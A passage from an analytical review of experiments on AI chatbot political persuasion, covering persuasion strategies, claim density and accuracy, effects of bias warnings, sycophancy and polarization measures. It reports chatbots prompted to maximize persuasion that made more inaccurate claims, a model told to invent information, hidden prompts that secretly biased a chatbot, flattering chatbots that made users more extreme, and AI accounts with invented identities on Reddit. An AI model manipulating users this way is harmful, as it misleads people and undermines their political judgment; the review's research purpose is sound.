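Commercial models gained much less, 0.6 points on an average of 9.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' drafts were too similar for the choice among them to matter much. The reward model also chose only among drafts that followed the same persuasion strategy, so a version that could switch strategies might do better.

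### Strategies and personal information

The researchers randomly assigned each conversation one of eight prompts. In the basic prompt, they told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. In five others, they told it to present facts and evidence, tell stories, point out that other people agree, use rhetorical techniques from parliamentary debates, or choose its own mix of strategies. In another, they told it to use moral reframing, which means tying a position to values the listener already holds. In the last, they told it to use deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the other person's views at length before arguing.

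The information prompt worked best, moving people by 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt. The next-best prompt beat the basic prompt by only 1.4 points. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the basic prompt, although deep canvassing has worked for human canvassers going door to door. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that such methods may work less well when a chatbot uses them, for example because people find it less empathetic than a person.

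Giving models personal information about participants made them only slightly more persuasive. The researchers tried putting the participant's initial rating and reasons into the prompt, training models on conversations that came with personal details, and giving such details to the reward model. The details included age, gender, education, ideology and party. On average, personalization increased persuasion by 0.4 points (95% interval 0.2 to 0.6), and no method increased it by more than 1 point. Argyle and colleagues also found that tailoring had only a weak effect. A chatbot without these details can still respond to what the user writes, which may be why adding them helps so little.

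To estimate what someone could achieve by combining all the factors, Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model to pick out the 500 conversations with the most promising combinations. These conversations moved people by an average of 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by an average of 26.1 points.

### Conversation against a single message

Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of having a conversation. GPT-4o's message moved readers by 6.1 points and GPT-4.5's by 6.9, each about two-thirds as far as a conversation with the same model did.

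A month later, the conversation's advantage over the message had nearly disappeared. In the same part of the study, the effect of a GPT-4o conversation had fallen from 8.8 points to 3.2, and the message's effect had fallen from 6.1 to 3.0. Hackenburg and colleagues emphasise that 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained after a month, depending on which of two conversations they measured. But the message kept about half of its smaller effect. On this evidence from one model, a campaign might gain little from holding conversations instead of sending text if election day is far off.

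*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) found a similar immediate gap between single messages and conversations about conspiracy theories. Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed, and a chatbot then argued against it. A single tailored message produced an estimated 79% of the reduction in belief that a whole conversation did.

### Counting the facts

Because the information prompt worked well, Hackenburg and colleagues looked at information density, which they define as the number of fact-checkable claims a chatbot makes in a conversation. "The minimum wage has been $7.25 since 2009" would count as one claim, but "workers deserve better" would not.

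GPT-4o extracted 466,769 claims from more than 91,000 conversations. A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted claims rated above 50 as accurate. They also hired two professional fact-checkers to assess 198 of the chatbots' messages. The human and AI assessments correlated at 0.87 for the number of claims and 0.84 for accuracy. All 198 messages came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the check did not cover the newer models that made the most claims.

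Prompts that produced more claims tended to make the chatbot more persuasive. Each additional claim was associated with an extra 0.30 points of persuasion (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38). With the information prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts. Across all combinations of model, training and prompt, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the differences in persuasion that the researchers could explain.

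### Do more facts cause more persuasion?

Hackenburg and colleagues randomized the prompts, so the information prompt caused the extra persuasion in their studies. But they did not randomize the number of claims, and a prompt that asks for evidence can also change a chatbot's tone, the length of its messages and the arguments it chooses, any of which could persuade people. The figure of 0.30 points per claim is therefore a correlation across prompts, and adding one more claim to a conversation might not have that effect.

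The experiment that limited a chatbot to human speed and length came closer to manipulating density. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues report that the restriction cut the number of claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. At 0.30 points per claim, 25 fewer claims should have reduced persuasion by 7.5 points, but it fell by only 4.2. The first dozen claims may persuade more than the next two dozen. The restriction also changed the pace and the amount of text, so it can't isolate the effect of the claims. In a separate analysis that included both claim and word counts, the number of claims was more strongly associated with persuasion. This favours the information explanation, though it is again a correlation.

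Costello and colleagues instructed one version of their chatbot to persuade people without using evidence or reasoned argument. It reduced belief in the conspiracy theory by 3.8 points on a 0-to-100 scale, compared with 10.9 for the normal version. Another version, instructed to inform people without trying to persuade them, reduced belief by 11.6 points, about as much as the normal version.

This is good evidence that a chatbot needs some facts and reasoning, but not that more facts are always better. When Costello and colleagues told the chatbot to be brief, it wrote half as many words and made about 18 claims instead of 26, yet belief in the conspiracy theory still fell by 13.8 points. The difference between the brief and normal versions could be due to chance. But the 95% interval, which runs from the brief version doing 1.5 points worse to 6.9 points better, excludes the loss of about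 2.6 points predicted by the figure of 0.30 per claim. Changing someone's mind about a conspiracy theory may also work differently from changing their view of a policy.

Removing facts can have side effects too. The chatbot without facts told more stories and appealed to empathy more. Lin and colleagues ran a test in which they stopped chatbots from using facts, and Chen and colleagues object that such a ban may make a model worse at conversation in general.

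Chen and colleagues also provide the strongest evidence against the simple rule that more facts make an argument more persuasive. They gave newer models the information prompt that had worked best in the *Science* study and compared it with a plain instruction to persuade. Overall, the information prompt made the models no more persuasive than the plain instruction did, but the results differed sharply between models. The table shows the November 2025 results as the percentage-point increase in the share of people on each model's side.

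| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |

The gains for Claude and Grok are small compared with the uncertainty in these figures. The loss for GPT-5 is more convincing because its predecessor, GPT-4.1, also did worse with the information prompt in August (12.7 points compared with 17.1). The prompt made the models cite more sources and numbers, as intended, but conversations with more sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others.

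The strongest association in that analysis was with calls to action, such as urging someone to sign a petition. GPT-5 made these unusually often under the plain prompt. Chen and colleagues warn against reading the association as causal. A chatbot may well suggest a petition because the user already sounds convinced.

Facts and reasoned arguments probably cause much of the persuasion, but nobody has established how much each additional claim contributes. To find out, researchers would have to assign chatbots to make different numbers of claims, such as 5, 15 or 30, in messages of the same length sent at the same speed.

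### Why the most persuasive chatbots were less accurate

Overall, 81% of the claims in the *Science* study were rated accurate in fact-checking. But several of the changes that made chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate. With the information prompt, 62% of claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% in one study and from 82% to 72% in another. The reward model lowered the open models' share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

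The 500 conversations with the most promising combinations contained 22.5 claims on average, of which 30% were inaccurate. The average conversation contained 5.6 claims, of which 16% were inaccurate. The 500 conversations therefore had roughly seven false or doubtful claims each, compared with about one in the average conversation.

A model can be made more persuasive without becoming less accurate, although some of the most effective methods reduced accuracy. Among the open models with identical conversational training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Training models to imitate successful conversations made them more accurate but not more persuasive.

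False claims could make these chatbots persuasive, or they could be a by-product of making so many claims. To test this, Hackenburg and colleagues told one Llama model to use made-up information. It was no more persuasive than with the ordinary information prompt. Its estimated effect was 0.7 points lower, a difference that could be chance. This favours the by-product explanation, but the test was weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

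Better evidence comes from comparing conversations with similar numbers of claims. Among these, Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that a chatbot was more persuasive when more of its claims were inaccurate. In their experiment on political bias, DiGiuseppe and Robison told their chatbot not to fabricate evidence, and it still changed many people's minds.

Falsehoods don't seem to put people off, either. In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' feeling that their partner had lied or made things up. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues conclude that accuracy will depend mainly on the people who build and deploy these systems, because the audience can't be relied on to notice errors.

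### When people think the chatbot is biased

In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested whether people's opinion of a chatbot affects how much its facts persuade them. The participants were 2,144 Americans who held at least one view that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT tried to talk each person out of one such view in three rounds of conversation.

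Before the chat, the researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four conditions:

- no information about bias
- a general warning that AI systems can be biased despite their designers' efforts
- a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the political side opposed to the participant's own
- the same partisan warning, plus facts about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a photograph of him with a politician from the other party

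Republicans in the last group read about Altman's donations to Democrats and saw him pictured with Nancy Pelosi. Democrats read about his donation to Donald Trump's inaugural fund and saw him pictured with Trump. All the information was true and the photographs were real.

Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning it fell by 0.86 points, a 28% smaller drop (95% interval 16% to 40%). The shorter partisan warning reduced the effect by 23%, and the general warning made no detectable difference. Without a warning, 34.4% of people abandoned their view entirely, compared with 22.1% with the strongest warning.

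The percentages may understate how much the warnings reduced persuasion, because every participant had a persuasive chat and nobody knows how much agreement would have fallen without one. If 0.20 of the 1.20-point fall was ordinary drift toward milder answers, the chat accounted for the remaining 1.00 point, and the strongest warning removed 0.34 of that, or 34%.

DiGiuseppe and Robison found in the transcripts that people who saw the strongest warning wrote more and argued back more. If they had simply stopped trusting the chatbot, they might have written less or brushed its arguments aside. The warning seems to have made them defensive as members of a party, which is more specific than a loss of trust in AI. Their general trust in AI chatbots fell by only 0.10 standard deviations, and people who had trusted AI more beforehand did not react differently to the warning.

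### When people know the chatbot wants to persuade them

A warning can make a chatbot's political arguments less persuasive without mentioning a party. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some participants that operators can instruct language models to persuade or manipulate people, and that a model may present only one side. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning cut attitude change by 48% (95% interval 37% to 60%) and did not significantly reduce trust in AI. Telling people which side the chatbot would take made no further difference.

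In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) compared this kind of warning with the sort of label European law requires. Their 1,500 British participants discussed issues from the *Science* study with a chatbot that used that study's information prompt. Support for the chatbot's position rose by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated. When people also saw the chatbot's persuasive instructions, support rose by only 6.3 points. The label alone gave participants no new information, since at least 98% of them in every group knew they were talking to an AI.

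Together, these four experiments suggest that people discount a chatbot's arguments when they suspect a motive behind them, and that learning it is a machine, or that machines make mistakes, has little effect. The experiments used different issues and warnings, so this pattern needs a direct test. The pattern may not extend to conspiracy theories, where Costello and colleagues told some participants that the AI would try to change their minds and found no detectable loss of persuasion (9.1 points compared with 10.9).

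Even the most effective warnings left about half of the attitude change in place, so trust in the source evidently doesn't fully explain chatbots' influence. People can find a chatbot's arguments convincing even when they suspect its motives.

### What the experiments did not try to change

The experiments in this section aimed to change attitudes or beliefs, and they provide little evidence about feelings toward political opponents. DiGiuseppe and Robison measured hostility toward the other party, but only before the chat, to test whether hostile people reacted more strongly to the warnings. The difference was not significant. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used a feeling thermometer, but to measure warmth toward the chatbot. The reward model in the *Science* study was trained to predict only attitude change. It would give two drafts the same score if each would lower Ruth's support for the wage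 rise to 58, even if one made her feel warmer toward Republicans and the other made her despise them.

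## Whether opinions become more extreme or further apart

A chatbot that changes many people's minds can leave a population more divided, less divided, or as divided as before, depending on who hears which argument. If it shifts everyone's opinion equally in the same direction, the two sides stay as far apart as they were, but if it strengthens each side's belief in the view that side already holds, they move apart.

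### Two ways to measure polarization

Attitude polarization describes one person's own position. It is the change in that position's distance from the midpoint of the scale:

attitude polarization = |answer after − midpoint| − |answer before − midpoint|

The vertical bars mean the size of a difference, ignoring its sign, so answers of 30 and 70 are both 20 points from a midpoint of 50. A positive result means the person has become more extreme, and a negative result means they have become more moderate.

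Group divergence describes two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans:

group divergence = gap between the groups' averages after − gap between them before

Suppose one person starts at 30 and another at 70, each representing a group. They are 40 points apart, and each is 20 points from the midpoint. The table shows three chatbots, each of which moves both people 5 points toward the position it argues for.

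| What the chatbot argues | Positions after | Persuasion | Average distance from 50 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the policy, to both people | 35 and 75 | 5 | 20 | 40 |
| Against each person's own view | 35 and 65 | 5 | 15 | 30 |
| For each person's own view | 25 and 75 | 5 | 25 | 50 |

A study that reported only persuasion would give all three chatbots the same score. When the chatbot argues for the policy to both people, the average distance from the midpoint also stays the same, because one person becomes more moderate by 5 points and the other more extreme by 5.

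Measuring only how extreme opinions are can miss a change of sides. Someone who goes from 40 to 60 has moved 20 points and changed sides, but both answers are 10 points from the midpoint of 50, so attitude polarization is zero. Kim and colleagues use a signed formula that would count this change as 20 points of moderation.

The parties can also move further apart without anyone's opinion becoming more extreme. If each party has one member at 30 and one at 70, both parties average 50. If the Democrat at 30 then moves to 70 and the Republican at 70 moves to 30, the gap between the party averages grows from 0 to 40, but everyone is still 20 points from the midpoint.

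Both measures, especially extremity, depend on how the question is worded. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $12 might strongly support raising it to $10 but be lukewarm about raising it to $17, so the same opinion would count as extreme on one question and moderate on the other.

### Do opposing arguments drive people apart?

Psychologists and political scientists argued about this question long before chatbots existed. In *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (1979), Lord, Ross and Lepper gave 48 students descriptions of two studies of the death penalty, one suggesting that it deters murder and the other that it does not. Half of the students supported the death penalty and half opposed it. Each side rated the study that supported its view as better, a tendency known as biased assimilation. Afterwards, supporters said they had become more supportive and opponents more opposed.

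If so, the same evidence had pushed the two sides apart. But the students estimated their own change by comparing their current view with their memory of their starting view. Someone who has just spent half an hour finding fault with the other side's evidence may feel more convinced and report a change, even if their answer on an attitude scale would be the same as before.

In *When Corrections Fail* (2010), Nyhan and Reifler had people read a mock news story suggesting that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion. Some readers also saw a correction. Conservatives who read the correction believed more strongly that Iraq had had the weapons than conservatives who did not. This is the backfire effect, in which a message moves people away from the position it supports, so that persuasion is negative. Argyle and colleagues describe the usual explanation, which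 is that people are motivated to argue against information that contradicts a strongly held view, and in some situations this can weaken, cancel or reverse the information's effect.

Later researchers mostly failed to find backfire. Wood and Porter (2019), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people, and no correction triggered it. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, also found none in large experiments on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty.

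In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), Coppock argues that people on both sides of an issue respond to the same information by moving in the same direction and by similar amounts. This is compatible with biased assimilation, because an opponent of the death penalty can rate a study that finds it deters crime as shoddy and still move slightly toward its conclusion. If Coppock is right, information that reaches everyone will shift opinion without changing the gap between groups much. The theory does not cover people who choose their own sources, and their opinions could still grow further apart because they hear different things.

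Experiments with chatbots are consistent with the evidence against backfire. When a chatbot disagreed with them in the Massachusetts experiment on psychedelics, strong opponents of legalization became more supportive of it and strong supporters became less supportive. Together, these shifts would bring the two groups about 20 points closer.

### One argument, two audiences

The results are less clear on whether people move in the same direction by similar amounts. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* tested written messages from GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 in late 2022, which typically moved readers by 2 to 4 points on a 0-to-100 scale. In the experiments on a smoking ban and an assault weapons ban, the messages worked better on people who already supported the policy. Each extra point of initial support added about 0.05 points of persuasion (95% interval 0.02 to 0.08). A reader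 who started at 80 would move about 3 points further than one who started at 20, widening the gap between them from 60 points to about 63.

Strong Democrats also moved about 5 points further than strong Republicans. Both policies were restrictions that Democrats tend to favour, so this does not show that Democrats are easier to persuade in general. These analyses were exploratory. Messages written by people showed the same party difference but no sign of working better on existing supporters. In *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* (Walsh, 2025), Robb Willer, one of the researchers, says that AI messages could increase polarization because they reinforced existing beliefs. This can happen without any backfire if both sides move the same way but one moves further.

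*The Levers of Political Persuasion* found the opposite pattern in its 500 most promising conversations, where people who initially disagreed with the chatbot moved much further than the average participant. This would narrow the gap between opponents and supporters. It happens partly because supporters have less room to move, since someone who starts at 90 on a 100-point scale can rise only 10 points. Both results depart from strictly parallel movement, in different directions, but neither side moved away from the argument in either case.

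*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a direct comparison of the parties. The researchers had 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats use GPT-3.5 for two tasks. They told participants nothing about bias, but added hidden text to each message that made the model liberal or conservative for some people and left it neutral for the rest.

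In one task, participants rated obscure topics on a seven-point scale, asked a chatbot about them, then rated them again. Conservatives usually favour two of the topics, covenant marriage (which is harder to end) and acting alone in foreign policy. Liberals usually favour the other two, multifamily housing and the Lacey Act, a wildlife law from 1900. The table shows the odds of a more conservative change of opinion with each biased chatbot, as a multiple of the odds with the neutral one. Numbers below 1 mean a more liberal change.

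| Topic usually favoured by | Chatbot | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | Liberal | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Conservatives | Conservative | 2.7 | 1.2 (could be chance) |
| Liberals | Liberal | 1.0 (could be chance) | 1.2 (could be chance) |
| Liberals | Conservative | 4.2 | 4.1 |

The liberal chatbot moved Democrats and Republicans almost equally on conservative topics, and the conservative chatbot did the same on liberal topics. Coppock's account predicts this, but with about 50 people per party and chatbot, the close match is partly luck. On conservative topics, the conservative chatbot moved Democrats but had no clear effect on Republicans, which would narrow the gap between the parties. Fisher and colleagues suggest that Republicans already agreed too strongly to move much further.

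On liberal topics, the "neutral" chatbot used for comparison moved people in both parties in a liberal direction. The liberal chatbot therefore added little to that shift, and the conservative chatbot's effect looks larger than it would if compared with an unrelated chat.

Fisher and colleagues also write that chatbots sharing a participant's politics produced even stronger shifts and reinforced more extreme opinions. The opinion task does not support this, because only two of the four comparisons between a same-side chatbot and the neutral one were significant, and the analysis measured the direction of change, not distance from the midpoint.

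The study's other task gives better evidence that same-side chatbots have an effect. Participants played a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans. In both parties, a same-side chatbot significantly changed all four allocations compared with the neutral one. Opposing chatbots also had large effects. Democrats who used the conservative chatbot cut education by 5.7 percentage points and raised spending on veterans by 5.5. Both parties' budgets would shift in the same direction if everyone used the same biased chatbot, but they would move apart if Democrats used the liberal one and Republicans the conservative one.

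A chatbot could also tailor its messages by sounding like a member of its audience. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, had GPT-4 write messages using the language and values of Democrats or Republicans, without naming a party. The messages argued for or against vaccine mandates, deportations and the claim that American elections are rigged, and 4,955 Americans read them. If people responded mainly to messages that sounded like their own party, an operator could push the two parties' opinions further apart by sending each party such messages in support of its existing view.

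Overall, a voice from the reader's own party had no clear advantage over one from the other party. The difference was 1.7 points when the messages argued for a position and 0.6 when they argued against it, and both could be due to chance. The reader's own party's voice did have a clear advantage in two cases, adding 4.3 points to messages claiming that elections are rigged and 3.7 points to messages against vaccine mandates.

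The imitation may have been poor, since readers identified the intended party correctly only 46% of the time. A more recognisable voice might do better. Researchers have also tried AI accounts with invented identities on Reddit, but they counted how often people changed their minds, not whether their opinions became more extreme.

### Chatbots that agree with the user

People who choose to talk to a chatbot may hear less disagreement than participants in persuasion experiments do. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied sycophancy, or excessive agreement and validation, in three experiments with 3,285 participants.

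In the first experiment described in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026), 1,083 Americans talked with GPT-4o. For some, the chatbot was told to affirm their view of gun control. For others, it was told to question that view or was given no special instructions. A control group talked about owning dogs and cats. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare, and the third added Claude and Gemini.

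The flattering chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and the disagreeable ones did the opposite. Both results count as persuasion, because each chatbot moved people toward the position it argued for. The flattering chatbot corresponds to the last row of the table with people at 30 and 70. Rathje and colleagues measured how extreme each person's attitudes were, but on an issue such as gun control, where most Democrats and Republicans start on opposite sides, flattering chatbots should also widen the gap between the parties.

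The third experiment separated the effect of facts from that of validation. Some chatbots gave facts supporting or opposing the participant's view, and others only validated or disagreed. The one-sided facts accounted for most of the increase in extremity, while validation mainly made the chat more enjoyable. This fits the evidence that facts and reasoning account for much of the persuasion when a chatbot argues against someone. It also means a chatbot with a neutral tone could still make people more extreme if it offered only the evidence on their side.

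Participants preferred the flattering chatbots and saw them as unbiased, but saw the disagreeable ones as highly biased. People discount arguments when they suspect a motive, so they may accept one-sided facts from an agreeable chatbot with little resistance. However, the chatbots in these experiments were instructed to flatter, and an ordinary chatbot might have a weaker effect.

### A chatbot that argues for the middle

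Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, tried to make people's opinions more moderate. In December 2024, 811 Americans chose one of seven positions on aid to Ukraine, from stopping all support (1) to doing whatever it takes to help Ukraine win (7). The midpoint (4) was to keep the current level of support, and Walter excluded people who chose it.

The other participants had up to six minutes to talk with GPT-4o. In the treatment group, the system prompt told the model to persuade people to choose option 4. If they would not go that far, the model was to aim for 6 with someone who started at 7, and for 2 with someone who started at 1. The prompt supplied different arguments for each side. The model could tell people who wanted less aid that it cost only about 0.35% of American economic output, and people who wanted more that the country had already given about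 $175 billion.

With this design, persuasion and moderation are nearly the same thing. A move from 2 to 3 is one step toward both the chatbot's position and the midpoint, 4. The two could differ only if someone moved past the midpoint, and very few people jumped to the matching position on the other side.

| Change after the chat | Moderating chatbot | Control chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Closer to the midpoint | 32.8% | 9.1% |
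| Further from the midpoint | 4.6% | 6.7% |
| Same answer | 62.1% | 83.7% |
| Same distance, other side | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The moderating chatbot reduced the average distance of people's opinions from the midpoint by 0.39 steps more than the control chatbot did, out of a possible 3. The standard error implies a 95% interval from about 0.26 to 0.52. Most people's opinions did not move. The chatbot's arguments showed no sign of backfiring, since slightly fewer people became more extreme after hearing arguments against their view than after talking to the control chatbot.

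The gap between liberals and conservatives fell from 1.86 to 1.58 steps in the treatment group and rose from 1.80 to 1.84 in the control group, a difference of 0.32 steps between the two changes (95% interval 0.08 to 0.55). If all liberals had started above the midpoint and all conservatives below it, moderation of 0.39 steps on each side would have narrowed the gap by 0.78. The actual effect was less than half of that because many people disagreed with their own side. Liberals averaged 4.7 before the chat, and since nobody started at 4, some of them must have started at 3 or lower. Moving those liberals toward the middle took them further from the average conservative.

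#### What the control chatbot was doing

The system prompt for Walter's control chatbot instructed it to make sure that participants "leave the conversation with stronger confidence in their chosen stance", to offer facts supporting their opinion, and to avoid questions that might raise doubts. Walter calls this chatbot neutral and argues that it separates the effect of persuasion from the effect of just discussing Ukraine. But it is very similar to the flattering chatbot in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, which made people more extreme.

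If the same thing happened here, part of the 0.39-step effect comes from outward movement in the control group, but that group's answers show little sign of this. More people in it moved toward the midpoint than away from it, and if everyone who moved did so by one step, the average distance from the midpoint fell by about 0.02 steps. Nearly all of the effect must therefore come from movement in the moderating chatbot's group.

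It is still unclear how opinions would have changed after a chat about something else. People often drift toward the middle when they answer a question twice. They might have done so here if the control chatbot's encouragement had not stopped them. If that drift would have been 0.1 steps, the moderating chatbot's own effect was about 0.3 steps. The true effect is probably smaller than 0.39 steps but unlikely to be zero.

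The control prompt is a bigger problem for some secondary results. People who talked to the moderating chatbot ended up slightly less certain of their opinion, enjoyed the chat less and trusted the chatbot less than people in the control group. The control chatbot's pleasant and reassuring manner could explain any of these differences.

Demand effects are another possible explanation. Walter argues that the chatbot's effect, a Cohen's d of about 0.42, is more than three times the size of a typical demand effect. That comparison is weak evidence against demand effects here, because the moderating chatbot had instructions to say openly that the middle position was best, while the control chatbot encouraged people to keep their existing positions.

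The follow-up survey is better evidence. About a month later, Walter invited the same people to what looked like an unrelated study, with a different researcher name, a new layout and extra questions on other subjects. Roughly 70% took part, and the effect on distance from the midpoint was still statistically significant. In the original experiment, the effect among those who returned was almost the same as in the full sample, so selective dropout does not seem to explain the result.

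### Moderation without persuasion

In August 2025, Walter compared the moderating chatbot with other ways of delivering the same arguments. The issue was whether the United States should admit fewer immigrants each year. One group talked with GPT-4o, one read the arguments as plain text, and one talked with a participant from the other side, who would earn $1 for changing their opinion. Walter again excluded everyone who started at the midpoint.

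| Group | Change in distance from the midpoint (steps) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI chat | −0.14 | −0.26 to −0.03 |
| Human chat | −0.10 | −0.22 to 0.03 |
| Plain text | −0.24 | −0.36 to −0.12 |

The differences between the groups could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that a chatbot works better than a page of text. In the AI chats, each additional argument was associated with about 0.10 steps less moderation. Walter suggests that the extra arguments added little that was new. Another possible explanation is that stubborn participants kept objecting, which led the chatbot to give more arguments.

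The experiment can't show how much moderation any of the three methods caused, because it had no untreated group. Excluding people who first answered 4, the midpoint, makes this problem worse. Suppose someone has no firm view and is equally likely to answer 3, 4 or 5 on any given day. They enter the study only if their first answer is 3 or 5, which is a distance of 1 from the midpoint. Their second answer will be 4 a third of the time, so the average distance for such people falls from 1 to 0.67 even without any discussion of immigration. If a little over two in five participants were like this, it would account for the whole change in the AI group.

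The participants who did the persuading provide a rough check. Their average distance from the midpoint fell from 1.87 to 1.75, almost as much as in the AI group, although nobody was told to moderate their views. Ordinary drift could explain this, but reading arguments for both sides and defending a middle position might also have changed their minds. The first experiment avoids this problem because Walter compared two groups that were equally prone to drift.

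*Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence* (Hruschka and Appel, 2026) reports two experiments run in early 2025 with a total of 1,035 Americans. Participants rated their views on Ukraine policy, the budget deficit, gun regulation and energy policy on 11-point scales. In the treatment groups, GPT-4o-mini then argued against each person's view on the issue where their rating was most extreme, either bluntly or while acknowledging their points. In some versions it also asked questions and used active listening. For comparison, a control group talked with the same model about firefighters.

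Choosing each person's most extreme answer tends to cause even more drift than excluding the midpoint does, but here it affects the control group equally. Hruschka and Appel measured distance from the midpoint, which they call issue polarization. Across both experiments, the blunt chatbot reduced this distance more than the control chat did (d = 0.28), as did the active listener (d = 0.27). Each difference is roughly 0.3 steps, from a starting distance of about 4 out of a possible 5. The first experiment alone showed no significant difference between the groups, so the evidence depends on combining the two experiments.

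A simple before-and-after comparison would overstate how much the political chats moderated people's opinions. Across all participants, including the control group, the average distance from the midpoint fell by 0.55 steps in one experiment and 0.63 in the other. If the political chats caused about 0.3 steps of moderation, the control group, who talked about firefighters, must also have moved about 0.3 to 0.4 steps toward the midpoint. About half of the apparent moderation in the political chats would therefore have occurred without them.

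Like Walter's chatbot, these chatbots always disagreed with the participant, so being persuaded again meant becoming more moderate for anyone who did not cross the midpoint. But disagreement does not always moderate people. Kim and colleagues detected no effect on attitude polarization in their experiment.

### Feelings toward opponents in Walter's experiments

Walter also asked participants, on 0-to-100 scales, how much they liked people with a very different opinion on the issue, whether they thought such people shared their moral values, and how well they could understand them. These questions are related to affective polarization, but they concern people on the other side of one issue rather than members of a party.

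In the experiment on Ukraine, the moderating chatbot made no significant difference to liking or perceived moral values. After the chat, understanding was significantly higher in the treatment group than in the control group. Walter attributes this to the moderating chatbot, but that is doubtful. The treatment group already scored higher on understanding before the chat (70.2 versus 67.8), which may account for at least part of the difference. The control chatbot's one-sided support could also have made opponents harder to understand.

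The experiment on immigration did not reproduce the gain. The table shows the average changes, with those that are statistically significant in bold.

| Question | AI chat | Human chat | Plain text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liking people who disagree | 2.5 | −2.7 | 0.7 |
| Believing they share one's moral values | **2.9** | −2.6 | 0.6 |
| Understanding their opinion | −2.7 | **−4.6** | **−3.8** |

The AI chat did better than the human chat on liking and moral values, and both differences were significant. But participants in the human chat knew in advance that they would talk to a person, and they started about 9 points higher on liking than the other groups. Their ratings may have fallen partly because that initial goodwill wore off.

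Finally, participants decided how much of a $1 bonus to give to someone who had started on the other side of the immigration question. The average gift was 20 to 25 cents in every group, with no significant differences between groups. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 7 or 8 cents, so it could have missed a smaller effect.

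## Whether feelings toward opponents change when opinions do

Walter's moderating chatbot moved opinions about Ukraine toward the middle without clearly changing how much people liked those who disagreed with them. One possible explanation is that people dislike their opponents partly because they think them selfish or stupid, which an argument about military aid does not correct. If they disliked their opponents only for their views, moving closer to those views should have made them dislike their opponents less.

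Several experiments have measured both opinions and feelings. Their results are hard to compare, partly because they asked about different feelings toward different people.

### Four ways to measure feelings

Researchers usually calculate affective polarization by subtracting warmth toward the other party from warmth toward one's own, so the score can fall because people feel warmer toward the other party or because they feel cooler toward their own.

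Ruth's score, her rating of Democrats minus her rating of Republicans, fell from 45 to 33 when a friendly Republican chatbot made her warmer toward Republicans. It would also have fallen to 33 if an obnoxious Democratic chatbot had lowered her rating of Democrats from 75 to 63 and left her rating of Republicans at 30. The score would be the same if she had grown colder toward both parties, rating Democrats 58 and Republicans 25.

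In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, people whose chatbot belonged to their own party but disagreed with them scored 3.1 points lower on affective polarization than people whose own-party chatbot agreed with them. Most of that difference, 2.3 points, came from cooler feelings toward their own party. When the chatbot belonged to the other party and agreed with them, the score was 5.3 points lower, mainly because they felt 4.3 points warmer toward the other party. Only the second result shows much of a drop in hostility between the parties, but researchers who reported only the difference score would describe both as depolarization.

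Some researchers avoid the problem by using only one of the thermometers. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) mainly uses warmth toward the other party. Hruschka and Appel instead asked people how warmly they felt toward "a person who would disagree" with them on a particular issue. That person may belong to any party. A Democrat who opposes gun regulation, for example, might be rating mostly fellow Democrats. Before the chat, the average ratings in their two experiments were 37 and 39 out of 100.

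Hruschka and Appel also asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how selfish, hypocritical, mean, open-minded, intelligent and empathetic such a person would be. These trait ratings measure beliefs about character, which could stay the same while someone's mood toward opponents changes.

Argyle and colleagues measure democratic reciprocity by how strongly people agree with four statements, including one about the importance of imagining how things look from an opponent's perspective. They suggest that reciprocity may rise before hostility between parties falls. That is plausible, but agreeing more strongly with such statements is not the same as feeling warmer toward opponents.

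### Changed opinions without more respect

In May 2024, Argyle and colleagues ran two experiments that measured both persuasion and reciprocity. One was about immigration (1,862 Americans) and the other about how schools should handle controversial political topics (1,819). GPT-4 argued against each participant's view in one of four ways:

- a single generic message
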